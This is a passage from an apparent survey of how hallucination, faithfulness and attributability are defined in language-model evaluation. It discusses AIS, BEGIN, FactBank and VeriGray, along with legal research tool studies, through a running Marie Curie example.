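Authors have no neutral terms for the two ways a model can respond to a false passage, and the words they use imply a view about which answer is better. *Context-DPO* (2024) calls the answer that follows the passage "faithful" and the answer from memory "stubborn". *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes following a false passage both as adherence and as "susceptibility". In one of its tests, the passage assigns a well-known person to India, and the paper calls answering "United States" "resistance".

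The best reason to count "Wood is magnetic" as a success is that a model often cannot distinguish a false passage from an outdated memory, since either one produces the same conflict between the two. A model that favored its memory would correctly reject the 1912 date, but it would also identify President Biden as vice president. Many people use retrieval because their documents are newer or more specific than anything the model has learned, so they need to know whether it will follow those documents when they conflict with its memory.

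The danger is clearest in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced real treatments with items ranging from unknown words to toxic substances, both in questions about which of two treatments works better and in the accompanying evidence from clinical trials. The frontier models they tested overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without warnings. Mo and colleagues conclude that models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness.

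That seems to conflict with the *FaithEval* results, where GPT-4o often did not follow the passage. But the tests differ in their material as well as in the age of the models. A model has no prior knowledge of a made-up word for a treatment, and a clinical trial looks more authoritative than a passage about magnetic wood. Neither study shows that models in general rely on their sources too much or too little.

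Repeating a known error is therefore a success in a test of whether a model can follow a source, but a failure if the user wanted the truth and the model had good reason to doubt the source. A test can measure how well a model follows a source without rewarding falsehood by using facts that no model could have learned. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) does this with imaginary facts. In one experiment, the passages mention a possible answer only hypothetically, so the model should decline to answer. A model unaffected by its memory should decline equally often whether the hypothetical answer is imaginary, agrees with its memory or contradicts it. Differences between the three groups show how much memory interferes.

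A system could also avoid the choice by writing "The document says 1912." This sentence is true even if the document is wrong. But it is a different claim from B, because it is about the document, not Curie. By Korman and colleagues' definition, the passage does not entail it, because the passage contains no statement about itself. A checker would have to remove "the document says" and test the rest.

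A sentence such as "The document says 1912" can be faithful to its source and still mislead. Someone who asked what year a prize was awarded will normally assume that the writer has no reason to doubt the date. If the system does have a reason, it should add that the prize was awarded in 1911. The source contradicts that correction, so a strict test would mark it as unfaithful even though it is true. A system that must take every claim from the source therefore can't warn the reader about that source unless it has a second document to cite.

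The scoring in *FaithEval* is more lenient about this than its instructions. A response counts as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so one that reported the passage's answer and then rejected it would pass. But the instruction to give only the "exact answer" discourages such a response. Warnings can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. In another part of the benchmark, two documents give different answers and the model has to reply "conflict". Adding this instruction to questions without a conflict lowered the average accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, from 90% to 85%.

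### Definitions that require both

Some users need an answer that is both true and supported by a source. Lawyers, for example, need both because a court will expect a correct statement of the law and a valid authority for it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools on just over 200 questions and judged each response on two dimensions.

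A response is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any false information. The third possibility is a refusal. Correct responses then get a second label. They are grounded if the key statements cite valid and relevant legal documents, misgrounded if a cited document does not support the statement or does not apply, and ungrounded if there is no citation. Magesh and colleagues combine these labels as follows:

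- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect or misgrounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.

If the Curie passage were a legal source, A with a citation to it would be accurate. B would be a hallucination because it is false. C with the same citation would also be a hallucination, because the passage does not support it. D would be incomplete without a citation, but a hallucination if it cited the passage, because the system would be making a false statement about its source.

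The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, at 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI or Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions, so it answered fewer than a quarter accurately. A low hallucination rate can therefore mean that a tool answers well or that it often doesn't answer. These figures are from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests.

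One response from a preliminary trial shows why Magesh and colleagues required more than faithfulness. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer was wrong, but it linked to a real case that describes this standard and that no court had overturned. A checker that compared the answer only with the linked case could well have approved it.

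The vendors' definitions were much narrower. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues say this claim can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question, even when the case was irrelevant.

Magesh and colleagues also define "grounded" differently from the usual sense in computer science. Under their definition, a response is misgrounded if the retriever supplies a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even if the model reports that case accurately. This suits lawyers, who are misled whether the retriever or the model is at fault. It is less useful to engineers, who cannot tell from the combined rate whether the retriever supplied bad documents or the model distorted good ones. The groundedness labels do not help them trace the source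 of false answers, because false answers are not given one. Magesh and colleagues restrict their definition to legal research and suggest that faithfulness to the input matters more for contract analysis or document summarization.

### Whether factuality is only support by a better source

Any test of factuality needs a way to find out what is true. Annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues consulted Wikipedia and Google. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes FActScore, a widely used automatic measure that defines factuality as the share of small facts in a text that a trusted source supports. FActScore assumes that the source does not contradict itself and that no one could dispute whether it supports a given fact.

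One argument against distinguishing factuality from faithfulness is that a checker can only compare a claim with documents, databases or other evidence, not with the world itself. On this view, every practical measure of factuality measures whether evidence supports a claim, and factuality is just faithfulness to a source that the evaluator trusts. Lage and Ostermann come close to this conclusion when they classify FActScore as a test for intrinsic hallucinations, on the grounds that the model should abide by the knowledge source.

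The premise is largely right, but the conclusion does not follow. An error in the reference used to check a claim does not change whether the claim is true. Suppose that Wikipedia gave 1912 as the year of Curie's Chemistry prize. A factuality test based on Wikipedia would then mark sentence B as true and C as false. Both verdicts would be mistaken, and any better evidence, such as a corrected page, could overturn them. The correction would not affect B's faithfulness to the Curie passage, because faithfulness depends on what that fixed passage supports, which no discovery about Curie can change.

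Faithfulness and truth also differ when the source does not mention a claim. The omission is enough to make the claim unfaithful, but it does not show whether the claim is true. When Cao and colleagues labelled an entity as non-factual because they found nothing about it online, they were judging truth by the rule for faithfulness. A benchmark does the same if it counts every fact missing from Wikipedia as an error.

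A factuality score is only as reliable as its reference source. Dong and colleagues point out that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president when they used it, but the summaries they were checking came from years when someone else held the office. A true statement in an old summary could therefore be marked false. Anyone who publishes a factuality score should name the reference source and its date, so that others can tell errors in the text from errors in the reference.

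## Attributability: the "according to the source" test

Readers have to work out what sentence F, "She won her second nine years after her first", means before they can compare it with the Curie passage. Replies in a conversation often have this problem because they depend on what someone said earlier. When a system can search millions of pages, readers also need to know which page to check. Under Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the framework that Rashkin and colleagues introduced in 2021, a sentence passes if readers can understand it, the system names a source, and readers would agree that the sentence holds "according to" that source.

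### A sentence that stands alone

The definition starts with the simplest case, a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand given only a time t, usually the moment of speaking. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader doesn't know who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify either, because the reader can't tell when he was that age.

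Along with the sentence s, the system has to provide P, a set of parts of some larger corpus K. If K is Wikipedia, P might be a single paragraph. K can also be a database of linked facts, with a few of its entries as P. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if and only if a generic hearer, with a chosen level of confidence, would affirm the statement

> According to P, s

where the hearer interprets s relative to t.

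In the main example from Rashkin and colleagues, P is a paragraph about George Harrison that gives his dates (25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001) and says that his debut solo album, "Wonderwall Music", came out in November 1968. The sentence s is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The paragraph does not mention his age, but a hearer can subtract one date from the other and affirm that s holds according to P. So the test allows arithmetic, as well as reasoning that combines several parts of the corpus. The time t matters for a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". The paragraph supports it in December 2021, the date used in the example, but would not have supported it in 2010.

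The definition sets no level of confidence. It also doesn't limit the size of P, so a system could in principle cite all of Wikipedia as P. Rashkin and colleagues ask for "sufficient and concise evidence" only when they explain what the framework is for. The generic hearer is an idealization that real annotators, who have different background knowledge, can only approximate.

### A sentence in a conversation

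Suppose a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Anyone following the conversation knows what this reply means, even though it is not a standalone proposition.

To capture that meaning, Rashkin and colleagues define a context c = (c_l, t), where c_l is the sequence of earlier sentences, including who said each one, and t is the time. An explicature of a sentence s in c, written E(c, s), is a rewording that a reader can understand without c_l and that has the same truth-conditional meaning, so it is true in exactly the same circumstances as s in c. If the meaning of s is unclear even in context, s is uninterpretable and E(c, s) = NULL.

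The full definition has four conditions. A sentence s in a context c is AIS if and only if:

1. The system provides a set of parts P of some corpus K along with s.
2. s is interpretable in c, so E(c, s) ≠ NULL.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)", interpreted at time t.

The table applies these conditions to several possible replies to the question about Harrison's age, with the Harrison paragraph as P. The explicatures come from Rashkin and colleagues.

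| Reply | Explicature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "he was 25 years old" | George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released | Passes |
| "25 years old" | The same | Passes |
| "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles" | "Wonderwall Music" was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles | Fails condition 4 |
| "it was 25" | None | Fails condition 2 |
| "Have you heard that album?" | Have you heard the album "Wonderwall Music"? | Fails condition 3 |

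A fragment such as "25 years old" can pass, because the user's question supplies the rest of the sentence. The reply about the Beatles is clear, but the paragraph doesn't mention the other members' albums. Rashkin and colleagues consider "It was 25" too ambiguous. Many people would be less strict, since a reader could guess that "it" means Harrison's age.

### Sentence F

Suppose F comes directly after sentence A, "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", and the system cites the Curie passage. "She" then refers to Marie Curie, and the reader supplies "Nobel Prize" after "her second" and "her first". The explicature is "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize nine years after she won her first." This is a standalone proposition, so only the fourth condition remains to be checked. The passage gives the years as 1903 and 1912, which are nine years apart, so F passes even though it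 is false, as the real interval was eight years.

This explicature deliberately contains no dates. Under the AIS guidelines, annotators must ignore the source while they work out what a reply means, taking the referents from the conversation, and then look for the facts in P. If a reader remembered the correct year and added "in 1911" to F, they would be judging a different sentence.

Under the same rule, the verdict on F depends on the conversation before it. With no earlier conversation, F fails the second condition because "she" has no referent. The passage mentions only one woman, but an annotator may not use the passage to work out who "she" is.

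A strict annotator might still reject F even when it follows A, because the passage doesn't say that these were Curie's first and second prizes. If she had won another in 1907, both sentences in the passage could be true while F was false. Most readers will assume that a passage listing someone's Nobel Prizes lists all of them, but the guidelines tell annotators not to make assumptions beyond what the text conveys.

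### Decontextualization

Finding an explicature is almost the same task as decontextualization, which Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) define in *Decontextualization*. Given a sentence s and the sentences before it, a rewritten sentence s′ is valid if a reader can understand it without the preceding text and if, read that way, it has the same truth-conditional meaning as s had in context. *Get the gist?* (2023) traces the term "decontextualization" to the paper on *ToTTo*, a table dataset whose annotators replaced "she" with an athlete's name.

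One of Choi and colleagues' examples shows what this definition leaves out. Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that "their best result thus far" was the 2018 final, which they lost to France. The rewritten sentence has to name the team and the competition, but it does not have to include Jon's implied answer, that Croatia has never won. Linguists call this an implicature. "Thus far" can stay because the definition assumes that the time of speaking is known.

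AIS inherits this exclusion, so by the formal definition a sentence can pass even if it suggests something that the source does not support. Reiter's basketball example, in which most readers wrongly infer that Isaiah Thomas played for the Grizzlies, would pass. Under the stricter guidelines for annotators, an output is not fully attributable if it is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context, so the sentence about Thomas would probably fail.

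Not every sentence can be rewritten this way. To build their training data, Choi and colleagues gave annotators 11,290 sentences from Wikipedia. About 31% needed no change, 60% needed some editing, and the annotators judged the remaining 9% infeasible to rewrite, often because the sentence was part of a longer story. These figures are favorable because the researchers chose sentences they expected to be easy. In a pilot study, news and literary texts were much harder.

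Annotators could also add helpful background, such as describing Charles Darwin as "an English naturalist and biologist". This is risky in a test of attribution because the description is a new claim. If P does not support it, the original sentence could fail because of something the system never wrote.

### Annotation in two stages

Rashkin and colleagues reduced the test for attributability to two yes-or-no questions. First, an annotator sees the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of the information is interpretable. If it isn't, the evaluation of that item ends. Otherwise, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it fully supports all of the information in the output.

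The researchers hide the source from annotators at first because people read cooperatively and fill in gaps without noticing. One caption in the guidelines reads "Mikhnevich and Avdeyeva finished with 19.66 metres." Someone who has just looked at the results of the women's shot put at the 2009 World Championships will understand it immediately, but someone who sees only the caption can't tell what the two finished, so the correct rating is "unclear". Rashkin and colleagues found hiding the source crucial for getting annotators to judge interpretability strictly.

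In the second stage, annotators put "according to the document" in front of the output and consider whether the result is accurate. They also imagine having written the source and consider whether the output represents it fairly, a test the guidelines take from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network. Annotators can flag an item instead of rating it if the text is corrupted, if the source is too short to make its subject clear, or if judging it would require expert knowledge.

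### The 2021 study

The systems in the study are long out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but it remains useful as a test of the method. The outputs came from four datasets: QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations), CNN/DM (news articles and summaries), and ToTTo. The researchers took 200 outputs from each system. Nine trained annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, rated them. Five annotators judged each output, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

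Agreement (alpha) on the attribution question was between 0.69 and 0.79 for all four datasets. Agreement on interpretability varied more, from 0.46 for the news summaries to 0.91 for QReCC.

The annotators agreed less well with experts than with one another. Two of the researchers rated 50 items each from QReCC and CNN/DM and settled their differences by discussion. Between the annotators' ratings and this consensus, alpha on attribution was 0.54 for QReCC and 0.61 for CNN/DM. Alpha on the interpretability of the news summaries was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts tended to be stricter. In one QReCC item, for example, a reply credits John Mayer with creating a nonprofit fund, but the matching sentence in the document gives only the surname. The annotators accepted the reply and the experts did not. Good agreement among annotators who trained together therefore shows that they apply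 the test in the same way, but experts may still read it differently.

The published AIS percentages include only outputs that passed the first stage, interpretability, so they can overstate the performance of a system that is often unclear. On QReCC, a small model without special training scored 82.6%, and the same model scored 87.9% after training on the dataset. But only 43% of the first model's replies were interpretable, compared with 99% of the trained model's. About 36% of the first model's replies passed both stages, as did about 87% of the trained model's.

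### Why human-written references scored so low

Human-written texts often scored worse than system outputs. In CNN/DM, annotators judged 86% of the human-written summaries interpretable and 54% of those attributable to the article, so fewer than half passed both stages. For a system that copied its summaries from the article, 99% of the interpretable summaries were attributable. The human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were all interpretable, but only 16% were attributable.

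Neither figure means that the writers were careless. The CNN/DM summaries are bullet points that journalists wrote to appear alongside an article. Some refer to a picture or headline, and others assume that readers follow the news. One summary adds that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article did not mention but sports fans probably knew.

The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations received documents but could use them as they liked, and they were meant to be engaging as well as informative. One participant, asked whether they had ever been to Kentucky, replied that their parents came from there, which no encyclopedia could support. The study also compared each reply with only one sentence from Wikipedia, which makes it hard for a chatty reply to pass.

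Such references are poor examples for a system that has to stay within its source. A version of the T5 language model trained on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations produced attributable replies only 40% of the time. Another version, with added controls to keep it close to the source, reached 92%. A test that rewarded similarity to the human replies could easily have ranked the first version higher.

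### How AIS differs from faithfulness

If a user supplies one document and the output is easy to understand, AIS and faithfulness judgments will usually match. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) notes that some authors use "faithfulness" for what it calls attribution.

Faithfulness and AIS verdicts differ if the system does not identify its source, because even a faithful answer then fails the first AIS condition. They also differ if the output is unclear, because most definitions of faithfulness do not require a sentence to be understandable without its source. The 2021 study tested only clarity and support. The researchers supplied the source for every item, so the systems did not have to identify one. The study's scores are in effect faithfulness rates for interpretable outputs.

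AIS does not measure truth or the quality of the source, and it makes no exception for the helpful, true additions that Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept. A true and relevant answer can therefore fail. In one example, a user asks when the New York subway opened, and the system replies "late 1904". The subway did open in October 1904, but the source gives only the year, so the answer is not attributable. In the Curie example, C and D fail for the same reason, even if the system cites the passage, while B passes.

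Irrelevant answers can be rated attributable, because annotators also judge relevance separately. In one example, a user asked what era the British Invasion in music took place in, and the system listed bands at the forefront of it. Annotators marked the reply as attributable because the source supported the list, although it did not answer the question. A system could get a perfect AIS score by answering every question with an accurate quotation from an irrelevant page, as long as it cited that page.

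Passing the test also does not show that the system used the source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this type of attribution corroborative in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies the training data that influenced an output.

### Questions, commands and opinions

A question such as "Have you heard that album?" fails the third condition because it contains no claim to check, even though the system has not made anything up. Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work, but suggest that annotators could either skip the questions in a reply or check what each one presupposes. Annotators who skip questions would miss some errors. For example, "Why did Curie's parents move to Paris before she was born?" presupposes a move that the Curie passage does not mention.

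AIS does not apply to commands either, though they are common in grounded generation. A system that answers questions about a leave policy might say, "Send the form to your manager by Friday." An annotator could reword this command as a claim, "Employees must send the form to their manager by Friday," and check it against the policy, but the definition has no rule for such rewording.

Opinions are declarative sentences, so they can pass if P expresses them. A reader must accept the opinion as the source's view, but it need not be verifiable. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who expanded the Palace of Versailles. The system correctly names Louis XIV and adds that he was "a very good person". The source describes his building work but not his character, so the reply fails. The same reply could have passed if the source had called him a very good person.

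### Generic replies in BEGIN

Conversation also includes replies such as "Hello there!" and "I don't know about that". An annotator who applied AIS literally would have to reject both, because the first makes no claim and the second makes a claim about the speaker that no document supports. If a text instead counts as faithful unless it contains an unsupported claim, the greeting passes, and the second reply also passes if annotators ignore claims about the speaker.

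Dziri and colleagues dealt with this by giving such replies their own category. Their benchmark, BEGIN, contains 12,288 replies that four language-model systems generated after training on three collections of conversations. Three annotators compared each reply with a short document and chose one of these labels:

- **Fully attributable:** the document supports all of the information in the reply.
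- **Not attributable:** the reply contains at least some information that the document cannot verify, including personal stories and opinions.
- **Generic:** the reply is too bland or vague to convey anything new.

They reason that a system that admits it doesn't know something is better than one that misleads the user, so a metric should not penalize the two equally. Alpha was 0.7. Overall, 23.5% of the replies were fully attributable, 70.1% were not, and 6.4% were generic. The attributable share would rise to 29.9% if generic replies counted as passes, or to 25.1% if they were excluded.

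Dziri and colleagues also tried to divide the unattributable replies into additions, contradictions and off-topic statements, but gave up after a pilot study because the boundaries were too hard to define. They left out the interpretability stage, saying that more than 90% of the conversational replies in the AIS study were interpretable. That figure holds for the Wizard of Wikipedia replies taken together, but two of the models tested on QReCC gave interpretable replies less than half the time.

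The new category exposed a fault in the automatic metrics of the time. Generic replies had a lower median score than unattributable ones on metrics based on similarity to the document, so a system could score higher by inventing something than by admitting ignorance. Dziri and colleagues also tested NLI models, treating the label "neutral" as equivalent to generic. But that label also covers plausible additions, which BEGIN counts as unattributable. This mismatch may partly explain why models trained only on ordinary NLI data scored between 26% and 36% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Models trained on examples made for the three categories reached 41% to 46%.

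The boundary of the generic category is somewhat arbitrary. "I don't know about that" counts as generic and "I love that film" as unattributable, although both are statements about the speaker that no document could support. They are classified differently because only the second tells the user something new. That distinction makes sense for conversation, but it requires judging informativeness, which AIS otherwise excludes.

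### Reported speech

News articles quote many claims that the journalist does not make. Suppose the Curie passage had a third sentence: "A museum guide said that she was born in Paris." Whether E, "She was born in Paris", is then attributable to the passage depends on how a hearer understands "according to". Some will accept "According to the passage, Marie Curie was born in Paris", while others will object that this is only according to the guide.

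The annotators of FactBank, a corpus of 208 news documents, followed the second view. They judged events with wording such as "According to the source, it is certainly the case that X", separately for the author and for the people mentioned in the sentence. If an article reports that analysts have said a company is vulnerable, the claim is certain according to the analysts, but the author counts as uncommitted. By the same reasoning, E does not hold according to the passage.

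Ordinary readers are much less strict, as de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) found in *Did It Happen?*. They took 642 events from FactBank and had ten people judge whether each one had happened or would happen. At least six of the ten agreed on 500 of the events. FactBank labels the author as uncommitted on 156 of these, mostly because the article attributed the claim to someone else. Readers marked 94 of the 156 as certain to have happened and only 21 as unknown. One article said that a chief financial officer had resigned and added "the company said", and all ten readers took the resignation as certain.

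Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, found the same tendency with 137 verbs: annotators often accepted a claim even when the verb did not commit the writer to it. For example, "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise" scored 1.7 on a scale from −2 to 2 as evidence that this US government agency was unwilling. BERT, a language model trained for NLI, showed the bias more strongly than people did, so a checker of this kind may accept quoted claims too readily. Newer models distinguish hearsay from fact to some extent. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), new information shifted a model's probability for a related hypothesis less when "learned" was changed to "someone said".

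These results do not show that quoted claims should pass the AIS test. Readers in both studies judged what was true, and in the earlier one they could use what they knew about the speaker, for example that a company is a good authority on its own resignations. AIS annotators judge what the source says. The NPR test supports a stricter approach to quoted claims, since a journalist who quoted a museum guide might well object to having the guide's claim presented as the article's own.

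Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *TofuEval*, a benchmark of summaries of interviews and city council meetings, which includes "stating opinion as fact" among its error types. In their example, a summary says that airlines have "forfeited" the right to regulate themselves, but in the source this is only the opinion of a speaker named Trippler. The rule has to be limited to opinions or similar statements, because a transcript consists entirely of what speakers said, and a rule against all unattributed speech would force a summary to name a speaker in every sentence.

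The best argument against treating a quotation alone as support is that articles often quote a claim to challenge it. De Marneffe and colleagues reproduce a report in which police deny that anyone tipped off drug dealers before a raid. According to the next sentence of the report, a reporter had accidentally tipped them off. If a quotation were enough for support, this report would support both the denial and its opposite.

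Keeping the speaker in the sentence avoids the problem. "According to the passage, a museum guide said that she was born in Paris" is accurate on either view. One CNN/DM summary that kept the words "Johnson said" after a quotation from a football manager passed the AIS test. The example is imperfect because the annotators apparently missed an error elsewhere in the summary, which says that the manager asked his players to write out a pledge. In the article, he wrote it and they signed it.

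Requiring the speaker's name every time would be excessive, because journalists often write "the company said" to show how they know something. A reasonable rule is that a quoted claim is attributable to the article if the writer relies on the speaker for that fact, but not if the writer only reports that the speaker said it. Under this rule, the finance officer's resignation is attributable to the article. Curie's birth in Paris is attributable only to the guide, unless the rest of the passage shows that the writer accepts the guide's word.

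## How much knowledge a reader may add to the source

Under AIS, a sentence passes if a "generic hearer" would agree that it holds according to its source. Any real hearer has to use some knowledge the source does not contain. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source lists the running times of "The Fellowship of the Ring" (178 minutes, for the theatrical edition), "The Two Towers" (179) and "The Return of the King" (201). The sentence to check gives the running time of the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know from elsewhere that these three films make up the trilogy. The reader also has to assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, because the source specifies this only for the first film.

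Even the sentence about George Harrison's age, which passes the test, requires a little outside knowledge. The source mentions "his debut solo album", and readers take "his" to mean Harrison partly because George is usually a man's name and musicians release albums. Readers could not understand a source without using some outside knowledge.

In a harder example from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, an article says that Jack Nicklaus received his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers can see that the article supports the summary only if they know that golfers receive a green jacket for winning the Masters.

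### The generic hearer

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues) objects that the generic hearer hides such differences. Annotation guidelines often don't specify how much common sense or external knowledge an annotator may use, so two careful annotators can label the golf sentence differently. The majority label then depends mostly on whether golf fans are a majority of the annotators.

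Rashkin and colleagues accept that annotators' cultural background and expertise will influence their judgments, and that annotators "inevitably draw inferences using individual world knowledge". AIS sets no policy on how much inference to allow, so its users have to decide for themselves.

Some cases remained borderline despite the strict guidelines. One document referred to a person only as "she" and "Veneman", while the system's reply named Ann Veneman. Three of five annotators rejected the reply. The guidelines also reject "the sarries" as a name for the rugby club Saracens because the article does not use it, though many rugby fans would know the nickname. Background knowledge affects the clarity stage too. One summary said that a football club's 42-year-old kit man "kept a clean sheet". Annotators found it unclear, and Rashkin and colleagues note that the verdict could depend on how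 well someone knows the sport.

One answer to the criticism is to define AIS relative to a specific group of readers, as Korman and colleagues already do for entailment. The golf sentence would then be attributable for golf fans but not for the general public. This definition would be precise, but it would require annotators from every relevant group.

### The definitions in VeriGray

Ding and colleagues gave a separate label to sentences that need outside knowledge. They used this label to build VeriGray, a benchmark for programs that detect unfaithful sentences in summaries.

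Let S be the source, W the facts about the world and x the sentence to check. The framework's original symbols for these are D, E and s. S ⊨ x means that S logically implies x, and ¬x is the negation of x. W excludes knowledge of language, such as word meanings and grammar, which any reader needs. The framework assumes that S and W do not contradict each other.

| Label | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
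| Explicitly supported | S ⊨ x, and every event, relation or state in x has an equivalent in S | The source states it, perhaps in other words |
| Implicitly supported | S ⊨ x, but x is not explicitly supported | The source implies it without stating it |
| Contradicting | S ⊨ ¬x | The source rules it out |
| Fabricated | S ⊭ x, S ⊭ ¬x and S ∪ W ⊭ x | The source does not rule it out, but does not imply it even with the help of world knowledge |
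| Out-dependent | S ⊭ x and S ∪ W ⊨ x | The source implies it only with the help of world knowledge |

The golf sentence is out-dependent. Ding and colleagues illustrate implicit support with an article about Eugene, the city that received the 2021 athletics world championships. The article says that Osaka "also" received the 2007 championships without a bidding process. A summary says that this was not the first time the championships were awarded without bidding, which the article implies but never states.

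A sentence is ambiguous if it or the source has several plausible readings that would receive different labels. Annotators keep all of those labels. In one example, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". In the source, only the protests are dated to 2007, so the label depends on whether "in 2007" refers to the move or the protests. Sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to tell the user more, get a separate label.

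### What the VeriGray annotators found

The documents came from *FaithBench*, an earlier benchmark. Ding and colleagues discarded its labels, kept the remaining documents' existing summaries and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. This produced 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences in total.

Two graduate students in language processing labelled the sentences, and a second annotator reviewed each label. They searched the web for external knowledge and had to cite a reliable page for every out-dependent sentence. Five judge models then flagged possible mistakes for the annotators to reconsider, except in sentences labelled out-dependent or ambiguous.

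The source explicitly supported 61% of the sentences and implicitly supported another 13%. About 15% were unfaithful, mostly fabricated. Around 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

About 6% of the sentences written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, were unfaithful, and another 16% were either out-dependent (reliant on outside knowledge) or ambiguous. A strict rule that failed all of these would give GPT-5 an error rate of about 22%, most of it due to how the rule treats outside knowledge and ambiguity. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because *FaithBench* chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about.

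Ding and colleagues also tested detectors. The best, GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the annotators had saved, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 without the pages reached 82.5%, and MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, reached 60.8%. However, these figures exclude the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, the categories that distinguish the benchmark. When Ding and colleagues tested the labels separately, every general model missed most of the out-dependent sentences, usually by calling them faithful.

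A second measure, ranking loss, does include the difficult categories. It is the share of sentence pairs with different labels in which the detector ranks the less faithful sentence higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The best detector scored 31.9%, and lower is better. No detector could score zero, because Ding and colleagues reduced each prediction to faithful or unfaithful, which forces many ties. Given the overall shares of the labels, a detector that perfectly separated the supported sentences from all others would still score about 17%.

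Distinguishing explicit from implicit support can help users filter out unfaithful sentences. A user who accepted only the sentences that the best detector called explicitly supported would keep more than 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of those kept would be unfaithful.

### Testing the definitions on the Curie sentences

Sentence D, "She was born in Warsaw", is out-dependent because the Curie passage does not imply it, but the passage and W together do. W alone also implies it. The golf sentence gets the same label even though the article supplies almost all of its content. So a developer who learns that 9% of a system's sentences are out-dependent cannot tell how many restate the source for people who know the subject and how many add unrelated facts from the model's memory.

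Requiring that W alone does not imply the sentence would not solve the problem, because W contains every fact about the world, including the fact that Nicklaus won six Masters. Every true sentence would fail the requirement, and the category would be empty.

A better repair is to identify the particular facts that the reader has to add. Call this set B. A sentence is out-dependent in a narrower sense if W contains some set of facts B such that

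S ⊭ x, B ⊭ x and S ∪ B ⊨ x.

For the golf sentence, B is the fact that golfers get a green jacket by winning the Masters. B alone does not imply that Nicklaus ever won, but B and the article together do. For sentence D, the natural candidates for B, such as an encyclopedia's statement of where Curie was born, imply the sentence without the passage.

A loophole remains, however, because B could include the conditional "If Marie Curie shared the 1903 Physics prize, she was born in Warsaw", which is logically true simply because its second half is true. This conditional does not imply D alone, but it does when combined with the passage. To close the loophole, B has to be limited to facts that someone could have reason to believe without already knowing x. Annotators would have to judge which facts qualify, so this rule is more an instruction for them than a formal definition. Following it would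 take little extra work, because VeriGray's annotators already cite a page for each out-dependent sentence and would only have to write down the fact they took from it. D could then have a separate label, such as "true addition".

Sentence C, "She won the Chemistry prize in 1911", raises a different problem because the passage gives the year as 1912, and the framework assumes that the source never contradicts the world. Under the definitions, C is both contradicting, because the passage rules it out, and out-dependent, because W implies it. Contradictory premises imply every claim, so sentence E becomes out-dependent too, and one wrong date leaves the fabricated category empty. No annotator would reason this way, but the definitions do not include the rule that an annotator would follow instead. Ding and colleagues removed documents that contradict themselves, but this does not exclude consistent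 documents that contain errors.

The narrower definition can handle C if it also requires that the source does not rule out x and that B is consistent with the source. C then counts only as contradicting, and E counts as fabricated. The definition also reasonably labels sentence F, that Curie won her second prize nine years after her first, as out-dependent, because the passage implies it once a reader adds that she won exactly two Nobel Prizes. F is still false because the passage gives a wrong date, so the out-dependent label guarantees truth only when the source is correct.

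Neither version specifies where knowledge of language ends and knowledge of the world begins. Golfers use "green jacket" almost as another name for a Masters win. The article implicitly supports the sentence if that use is part of the phrase's meaning, but the sentence is out-dependent if it is a fact about golf. The nickname "the sarries" raises the same question. Someone still has to decide what an ordinary reader of English knows, so the judgment still depends on a generic hearer.

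### Earlier labels for outside knowledge

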